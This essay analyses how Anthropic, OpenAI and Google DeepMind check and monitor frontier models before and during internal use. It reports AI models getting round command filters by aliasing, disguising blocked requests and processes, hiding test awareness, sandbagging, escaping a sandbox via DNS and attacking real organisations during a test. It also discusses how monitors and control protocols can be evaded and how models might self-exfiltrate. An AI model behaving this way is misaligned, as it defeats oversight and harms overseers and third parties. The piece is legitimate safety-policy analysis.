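In April Anthropic promised to repeat the check for future models. It also planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier checkpoint and to run more of them inside the tools staff use.

Little public evidence shows whether Anthropic ran a similar check on later models. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, has a section on a check before internal use. The company's August post on its safety improvements doesn't mention one either. Anthropic may have made the check so routine that it no longer thought it worth describing. But outsiders can't tell from these documents how long, if at all, Anthropic tested the later models before giving staff access.

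The tests did improve. For Mythos 5, the automated audit ran about 2,900 sessions, some with real tools on isolated computers and copies of Anthropic's code. Anthropic started 86 of the scenarios from real internal sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to subvert the company or its safety work. This partly solves the problem of faking long sessions. Because these sessions come from work staff have already done, testers could use them on the next model before anyone else gets access.

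When staff used Mythos 5, it got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, in under 0.01 per cent of monitored completions for both models. One agent got past a filter that blocked the command "git" by defining the letter G to mean "git". In another case, agents that had accidentally been assigned the same workspace shut down one another's processes and disguised their own to keep them from being shut down.

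The check matters even more for a model that will never be released, because no release assessment will follow to catch what it missed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 14 August that it had built Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which it intends to keep for internal use. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a LessWrong post on the company's August risk report, sets out the case that the risk is low. The arguments are that models are probably bad at hiding misbehaviour, that similar earlier models have shown no severe and pervasive misalignment, and that monitoring would probably catch repeated attempts at harm. As the post summarises them, none of these arguments depends on the model having passed a test before staff began using it.

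Most of the changes Anthropic announced in August apply once an agent is running. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also described existing safeguards, such as an automated review of infrastructure code changes before they take effect.

### Was a day enough?

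There is a reasonable case that the check was enough for internal use. The behaviour that the testers missed was rare, and Anthropic judged that the risk had been manageable. Internal use revealed the problems early enough for the company to change the training, which it did at several points, and it saw nothing as severe in the final version. Some safeguards also worked as intended. When auto mode stopped the model from launching a program with extra permissions, the model said the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same request, which auto mode also blocked.

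A longer check might not have helped much, because the same auditor would still have had trouble with long sessions and the model was rather good at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this in its reasoning.

The argument for relying on monitoring is strongest when a model would have to misbehave many times to do serious harm. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of five independent attempts is about 92 per cent, and staff can then step in. If a single attempt could do lasting damage, the chance stays at 40 per cent, and a monitor that reads the transcript afterwards may notice too late. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic makes the argument from repeated attempts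 only for reversible threats. It argues separately that it could deal with a model that copied itself out of the company or kept running in secret inside it.

Even for reversible harm, the attempts may not be independent, because one blind spot can hide all of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. Models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to look back. Anthropic admits it had watched its evaluations less closely than its internal coding agents, but it still had more than a hundred thousand chances to notice and missed them all for the same reason. Monitoring may also get harder, since Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at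 completing covert side tasks undetected.

A quick check followed by monitoring is therefore sensible for damage that staff can undo, such as a cancelled evaluation. It is too weak for an unnoticed change to the next model's training data, because the change might do harm before anyone reads the transcript. Anthropic likewise urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. Anthropic's own staff used the model in model training and security, although the model had no permission to manage access controls.

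Anthropic could have followed its own advice without lengthening the check by widening access in steps. Staff could have used the model for ordinary coding first, and on the training pipeline and security systems only after some weeks of monitored use. This would have slowed work in some of the areas where a more capable model was most useful.

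## Anthropic's risk reports and their separate claims for internal and external use

Until February 2026, how much Anthropic had to prove about misalignment depended on what its models could do. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

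In October 2025, Anthropic produced a pilot report on its existing models, intended to be roughly the kind of case its policy would later require. It wanted to find gaps in its safety plans before that requirement took effect, and to try out a process for internal and external review.

Meanwhile the threshold was getting harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible precaution, because a company that waits until it is sure a model has crossed a threshold may write its case too late.

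Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the rule.

### Reports on a schedule

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy on 24 February and has revised it four times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still cited it as the company's policy on 12 November.

Version 3 requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Each report must describe what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards apply and how much risk remains, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions.

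Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the standards of safety into a column of recommendations for the whole industry, next to a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

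That is a decent argument against an unconditional promise to stop training, but a weaker one against a promise to have evidence before internal use. A rival would gain much less if Anthropic's staff kept a new model away from the training code for a few weeks.

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay under two conditions. The first is that it has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. It expects that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether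 either condition holds. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

For misalignment, the biggest change is therefore that work can continue by default while Anthropic prepares its next report. The old rule required an affirmative case for a model past the threshold.

### Sabotage that nobody can undo

Version 3.4 has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which depends on how people use a system as well as on its abilities. A system meets it only if people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge. Together these must also make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely in future, in a way that nobody can reverse.

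This definition includes both reversibility and exposure, so a model could cross the threshold just by gaining access to the company's code. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could manipulate how those companies train successor models and the evidence they use to judge safety. The threshold may later apply to systems used by governments and other high-stakes users. In the policy, Anthropic accepts the argument that METR and Apollo Research made on this point in 2025.

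At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rely mainly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects a developer to need some combination of:

- restrictions on access, with review of code changes
- tests showing that models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage
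- monitoring or restriction of internal use
- evidence that models have no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

Only the last is evidence of alignment, so a badly misaligned model could still meet the standard.

Anthropic commits only to describing in its reports its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to keep meeting the stricter recommended standard but does not guarantee this, partly because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

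It also says that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. This is roughly right for poisoned training data, because staff who find the poison can discard the data and retrain. It is much less accurate for a model that copies itself to outside computers, since staff might notice within an hour and still never get the copy back.

### When Anthropic must report an internal model

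A risk report must cover every model that Anthropic has released by a chosen coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. This category includes, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

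If staff start using a model the day after the coverage date, the next scheduled report may be seven months away. But if Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed.

This gives internal use the looser timetable, even though it is the more immediate danger under Anthropic's own threshold. Outsiders can see a release but not the private judgment that starts the 30 days, and by then staff may have been using the model for weeks. Thirty days is also about twice what Delaney and colleagues would allow.

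Neither of Anthropic's reporting rules requires proof before internal use begins. The next scheduled report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. That should improve later decisions, but it can't undo a change the model has already made to its successor's training. Reporting later does allow for better evidence, as Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use showed. A short statement before use, followed by a fuller analysis, would provide some justification in advance and still make use of the later evidence.

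### Mythos Preview and the February report

Anthropic published its first risk report under version 3 of its policy on 24 February, the day that version took effect. That day, after the 24-hour check, it also gave its staff access to Mythos Preview. The report did not cover the model, and Anthropic published its analysis of the model's misalignment risk on 7 April.

Critics think this was too late. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking its own rule.

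If the current 30-day rule had applied from the first day of general staff use, the deadline would have been 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published. Anthropic could reply that the 30 days start when it makes a determination about risk, and that it needed evidence from internal use to make one. But it would be odd for a company to worry enough about a model to hold it back from staff, and then need several weeks to decide whether it might be riskier than the last one.

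The case for including the model in the February report itself is weaker. A report published on the first day of general use could have disclosed the model's existence and the quick check's findings, but not much about how the model behaved at work.

The July revision largely settles this question for future reports by introducing a coverage date. A report can now leave out a model that staff first use on publication day without breaking any rule. Anthropic says the change is meant to make reports more thorough, because authors no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice. That is reasonable for a document of nearly 200 pages, but the 30-day rule is now the only protection against a long delay in reporting on a new internal model.

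### How the August report adds up the risk

Anthropic published its next scheduled report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

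The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable model that the company has kept for internal use. It considers eight routes to catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic itself: a model could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage particular safety projects, leave backdoors in code for later models, poison their training data, escape from the company, or run secretly inside it. The other two involve rival AI developers and major governments.

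Anthropic then distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Some is known, because staff have seen it. Some may be unknown, severe and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of situations. And some may be unknown and severe but context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. The expected harm from each kind is

*m* × *h* × *f*

where *m* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and *f* is the probability that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic argues for the size of these terms in a series of numbered claims.

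| Kind of misalignment | *m* | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by *h* (claim 4) | Included with *m* | Low (claim 5) |

The remaining claims are that the eight routes cover enough of the danger (claim 7), that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low (claim 8), and that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1). Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that would reveal bad behaviour.

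Claim 1 matters most because many of the other claims rely on it. Anthropic infers that severe misalignment is unlikely in its new models because it has not found any in earlier models or in its alignment tests. But a model that could hide its misalignment well might show no sign of it in either. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. Mythos 5.1's skill at covert side tasks has probably made claim 1 harder to defend since July.

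Claim 2 was incomplete when Anthropic published it. The company considered the known misbehaviour of its models worrying but not catastrophic, and attributed most of it to the models trying too hard to finish their tasks. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported on 4 August.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A hacking test without safeguards is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in office work.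 But this happened too often to dismiss as a freak event, and a claim that known misalignment does little harm should have addressed it.

Later evidence from internal use was milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassing restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

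### Reversible and irreversible threats

Claim 5 concerns *f*, the chance that safeguards fail. It applies to known and context-dependent misalignment, and Anthropic splits the claim according to how reversible the harm is and where the model is working.

| Claim | Threat | Anthropic's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Reversible threats from internal use, apart from diffuse sandbagging | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe | A model would have to try repeatedly, and monitoring would catch it |
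| 5.2 | Diffuse sandbagging | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe | It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and staff may detect it |
| 5.3 | Irreversible threats from internal use | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe | The company could stop an escaped or hidden model before it did catastrophic harm |
| 5.4 | External use | Catastrophe is unlikely compared with internal use, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it | Outsiders use the models less, and more conservatively |

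The argument for claim 5.1 has four steps. A model that set out to do harm would probably make many attempts. Many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff would then probably prevent the harm. Each step is plausible, but the argument works only if all four hold. If each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each step would need to be about 97 per cent likely.

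The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR (2026) concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models. This supports claim 5.1, but it would support the claim much less for a model that could plan the attack without writing anything down. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could reason further this way than its predecessor.

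Monitoring also has to be switched on, and a safeguard Anthropic believes it has can be missing from a large amount of traffic for months. The Next Web drew attention to a disclosure elsewhere in the August report that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without the filters that block help with biological weapons, over 11 months from May 2025 to April 2026. Those filters guard against misuse, so their absence did not make any model more likely to sabotage the company.

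Diffuse sandbagging needs a separate argument because there is no single attempt to catch. A model might do slightly worse on thousands of safety research tasks while working normally on everything else. Staff could redo the work if they discovered the sandbagging, but a mediocre experiment looks much the same whether it results from low effort, bad luck or dishonesty. Anthropic admits that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, so claim 5.2 has to rely heavily on the argument that poor research alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That seems right while people do much of the research themselves. If models did nearly all of it, the company could come to rely on safety methods that nobody had seriously tested.

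Claim 5.3 is about *q* in the earlier formula, the chance that a misaligned model does irreversible harm before anyone catches it. Anthropic thinks such harm would most likely come from a model that escaped with its own weights or kept running secretly inside the company. In either case the model would need to take further steps to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic expects to intervene in time.

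This leaves poisoned training data and hidden backdoors mainly among the reversible threats, where they belong if staff find them before the next model is in use. Otherwise, the next model may help to hide them, and retraining it may no longer be enough. The boundary between claims 5.1 and 5.3 therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic notices them, which is what claim 5.1 is meant to establish.

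Anthropic describes catastrophe as "likely" to be prevented in both cases, even though a failure would be far worse when the harm is irreversible. If the standard of proof depended on reversibility, it would be higher for claim 5.3. In Anthropic's defence, *f* is only one of three terms. Suppose a context-dependent flaw has a 1 per cent chance of existing and causing an irreversible threat, and safeguards fail 30 per cent of the time. The chance of an unstopped threat is then 0.3 per cent. But the 1 per cent and some of the confidence in the safeguards both rely on claim 1, so a mistake about the model's ability to hide would make both the 1 per cent and the 30 per cent too low.

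### Why external use counts for less

Anthropic considers its safeguards weaker outside the company. It thinks they are likely to prevent a catastrophe in internal use, but only "somewhat" likely to do so in external use. It still judges external use less dangerous, because it thinks customers use the models in lower volumes and more cautiously than its own staff do. For example, if external use offered a tenth as many opportunities for serious sabotage and safeguards were twice as likely to fail there, the external risk would be a fifth of the internal risk.

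The claim about volume is surprising, because release normally multiplies the number of tasks a model performs. It is true of Model 2, which has no outside users. For a widely released model, it makes sense only if most outside tasks, such as help with recipes or spreadsheets, add very little to the risk of sabotage. That would be the case if sabotage required access to model training, security systems or other sensitive assets.

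Claim 5.4 is therefore about how customers currently use the models, and it could become false even if the models do not change. A rival AI company might give a released model as much access to its training code as Anthropic gives its own models, or a government might let such a model draft and carry out important decisions. Anthropic would not control the monitoring in either case. These are the last two of Anthropic's eight routes, and the policy likewise expects the threshold to reach governments eventually.

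thezvi objects that the report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models, and thinks this odd even if such attacks would seldom amount to a catastrophe by themselves. The omission matters more for release than for internal use. The UK incident took place in an outside organisation's test, and a model that attacks strangers can do serious damage without ever touching a training pipeline.

### Misalignment that starts after the check

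The August argument assumes that a model either is misaligned or isn't, and relies on tests and monitoring to detect misalignment. Redwood Research had already criticised Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview for a similar assumption, because dangerous goals can also arise during use and spread between copies.

Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer, although still quite unlikely for the models of the time. A model that becomes misaligned only in use has no misalignment to hide during testing, whereas one that became misaligned in training would have to hide it through most of its later training and testing. Ambitious long-term goals may also spread more readily than other quirks, because a copy with such a goal benefits from getting other copies to pursue it.

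One reply is that a copy doesn't choose when it goes wrong, so the first attempts to spread would probably happen where people would notice them. Redwood doubts this because copies without a good opportunity might not try at all, so the attempts that did occur could be concentrated where they were most likely to succeed.

A small monthly risk of misalignment would soon outweigh a good test result. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of being misaligned when staff start using it, below the 0.9 per cent limit for wide internal use in the invented example. If it has a further 0.5 per cent chance of becoming misaligned each month, the total risk reaches about 1 per cent after one month and 3.4 per cent after six. The risk would therefore exceed the limit before the next scheduled report was due.

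Of the company reports Redwood reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview explicitly discussed this kind of spread. Redwood thought the analysis was largely good, but criticized the later sections, including the overall risk assessment, for never referring back to it. It asked Anthropic to add spread between copies as a separate route to catastrophe, and to discuss whether a model's motives would stay stable throughout its use.

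Anthropic did not add the route in August. Its new category of context-dependent misalignment is a partial answer, because it covers a model that goes wrong only on certain tasks. But spread could turn context-dependent misalignment into the pervasive kind, against which Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of a context-dependent flaw, and safeguards fail against 10 per cent of such flaws. The chance of unstopped harm is then 0.5 per cent. If a fifth of the flaws spread, and safeguards fail against 40 per cent of those, the chance rises to 0.8 per cent. Estimating the risk from each of the three kinds of misalignment separately and adding the results would miss this increase.

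### Who checks the argument

The August report includes about two pages of review by Claude, the model family under assessment. This review may catch errors of reasoning, but a misaligned model would have an interest in approving the report. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. According to thezvi, the trust had not done so in August but should next time.

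METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A review on these terms can find a bad inference but can't establish whether the monitoring works as Anthropic describes.

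METR also received extensive private data for the part of the report on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

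On 9 November, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends a much stronger case on misalignment. A developer should argue that training has not given its models dangerous goals, or that the models are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems may by then have done much of the research behind this argument, so the developer should also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

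Anthropic has committed to an outside review of any significantly redacted report that covers a highly capable model. It has declared the threshold for such models met based on models it has yet to build, but its newest released model apparently falls short. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next report covers no highly capable model and needs no outside review.

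## Stage-by-stage requirements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's risk reports mostly justify internal use after it has begun. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules about what must happen first, but the companies apply these rules to different models and accept different kinds of evidence.

The scheme that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 combines four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, confining them, blocking dangerous requests and actions with automatic classifiers, and monitoring what the models do so that someone can step in. If one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or at least raise an alarm. 日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI relies on them to different degrees at each stage.

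| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments in an isolated environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Ordinary staff work outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

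An OpenAI model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

### Why training gets containment

OpenAI doesn't ask for proof of alignment during research because it thinks nobody can supply it yet. It says the science isn't advanced enough to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

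It gives three more reasons for strict controls at this stage. Models in training may not have finished their safety training and reviews, researchers sometimes run much larger set-ups than customers do, and people don't review most of what the agents do. In the earlier formula, unfinished training raises *p*, the chance that the model is misaligned, and thousands of unreviewed agents raise *q*, the chance of irreversible harm before anyone catches it.

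OpenAI now uses three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the host computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break through these barriers. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim that these environments were impossible to breach.

Three barriers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1 per cent of the time. But a model clever enough to get through one barrier may well be clever enough to get through the next. If a model that gets through the first has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the others, all three fail 2.5 per cent of the time, 25 times as often.

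The agent that reached a chatbot in September got out through a fault in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then blocked that route at two independent layers. This is the right kind of fix because a single configuration mistake should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

### The 35-second halt

OpenAI announced Control Room, its central system for tracking and stopping research jobs, on 9 November. Once someone orders a halt, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. The delay arises because the servers briefly store the result each time they check whether a job still has permission to run. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

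If Control Room goes down, frontier research models stop producing output. This is perhaps the best feature of the design, because an agent that disabled the system to avoid being stopped would stop itself.

Thirty-five seconds is quick by human standards but rather slow for stopping a large group of agents. If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take another 70,000 actions before the halt took effect. The 35 seconds are also counted from the order to stop, so a person or system has to notice the problem first. The pause is automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

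A model that quietly altered some training data would not set off such an alarm. The halt therefore lowers *q* a lot for conspicuous breaches but hardly at all for subtle sabotage.

### Internal use is where the alignment tests begin

Once OpenAI's staff use a model for ordinary work, the sandbox no longer protects the company's systems, so OpenAI relies less on containment. Before allowing this use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily the company could monitor the model if it didn't.

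Some of the alignment tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing safety or security restrictions. Others replay records of staff work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see what the new model tends to do in the same situations. Anthropic did something similar in its 24-hour check on Mythos Preview.

The monitoring tests measure how much a model reveals about its own misbehaviour. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything down. This is worth testing separately because two models with identical alignment results can pose very different risks. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned, and monitoring would catch nine in ten harmful acts by the first but only four in ten by the second. The chance that a model is misaligned and its first harmful act goes undetected is then 0.2 per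 cent for the first model and 1.2 per cent for the second.

After staff get access to a model, OpenAI runs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as it does for the public, which closes one of the gaps between internal and released systems that Kwon and Casper described. By default, employees who use Codex must also use Auto-Review, which checks whether an action looks dangerous and returns it to the employee if so. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, watching especially for models that move data out of the company or send confidential material to unauthorised places.

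That emphasis is understandable after a summer in which agents leaked users' images. But a misaligned model could do its worst damage without sending anything outside the company. It could weaken the code that trains its successor, and a monitor tuned to detect leaks might classify this as a routine change by a coding agent.

### What OpenAI adds before release

Before release, OpenAI runs a wider set of alignment and safety tests. For its most advanced models, an automated system attacks the safeguards again, and OpenAI publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations test its most capable models. OpenAI also re-examines the alerts from internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

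That last step makes internal use a source of evidence for release, though the company gets this evidence only after taking the internal risk.

After release, AI agents and human reviewers monitor activity across many accounts at once. They look mostly for misuse, such as hacking, work on biological weapons, and distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. They also look for misaligned behavior by the model itself.

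Outside testing comes late in this sequence, so a model may have been working on the company's own code for weeks before an outsider tests it for release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The pilot includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. It could raise the standard for internal use, but only if the assessors see a model before the staff do.

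### Who can say no

Under OpenAI's scheme, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can review the decision at each stage, but a review isn't guaranteed. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last rewrote in April 2025, the group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, which can accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive material.

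The advisory group has a firmer role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if people disagree, the group decides. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. This is important for containment because OpenAI can learn as much about the sandbox from an escape that did no damage as from one that did.

### The older rule, based on capability

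OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its requirements first on what a model can do, and then on what the company plans to do with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, alongside a newer document about its legal obligations.

The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas in which AI could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in an area if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

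A High model needs safeguards before deployment, but the details vary by area.

| Area | What a High rating requires |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

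If a model is rated Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Cybersecurity is the only area where the table mentions misalignment. The framework gives a good reason for this: a model skilled at hacking and able to act on its own for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. Oddly, self-improvement has no matching entry, though a model that does a large share of the company's research is well placed to influence its successors even if it is mediocre at hacking. Another provision partly fills the gap by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model can act autonomously for long enough and is High or Critical in any area.

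Even those safeguards needn't include evidence of alignment. To show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, the framework suggests five possible claims:

- the model can't carry out such tasks by itself
- it applies human values in new situations
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm
- oversight would detect and stop the harm
- the system around the model gives it no way to act.

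Only the claims about values and instructions are about alignment. The others could be true of a model that wanted to do damage but had no means or opportunity. Under Anthropic's recommendations for high-stakes sabotage, a developer could likewise rely on either kind of claim.

### Astra and the rule about stopping

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the cybersecurity threshold. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

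Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had a Critical standard to meet, and the April 2025 version contained none. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now called the original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that OpenAI had put in place requirements that varied with the level of risk.

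OpenAI kept some of its Astra work going and later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. EconoTimes reports the same rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but GPT-6.2 Astra is now one of the company's public models, so a Critical rating has slowed development without ending it.

That is compatible with the rule, which allows work to resume once suitable safeguards exist. But OpenAI had to decide what counted as suitable when it already had the model and could see what it was losing with each week of delay. A standard written a year earlier would have been harder to tailor to the work people wanted to continue.

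Containment is less dependable for a model that is Critical in cybersecurity than for one that is Critical in biology, which poses no special threat to its own sandbox. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity is by definition good at breaking into well-defended computers, and its sandbox is one. In the invented example, a sandbox that leaks cuts the acceptable probability of misalignment from 4.8 to 0.9 per cent. The case for accepting containment in place of alignment evidence is therefore weakest for the models where OpenAI now relies on containment most. The company seems to have recognised this in August, when it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run.

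### Google extends its reviews to internal use

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally focused on external releases. When a model reached a relevant Critical Capability Level, a level of ability that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, the company reviewed a safety case before releasing it. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reached the Critical Capability Levels for advanced AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company acknowledged that these deployments could also be dangerous, partly because developers were likely to build the models into their own research.

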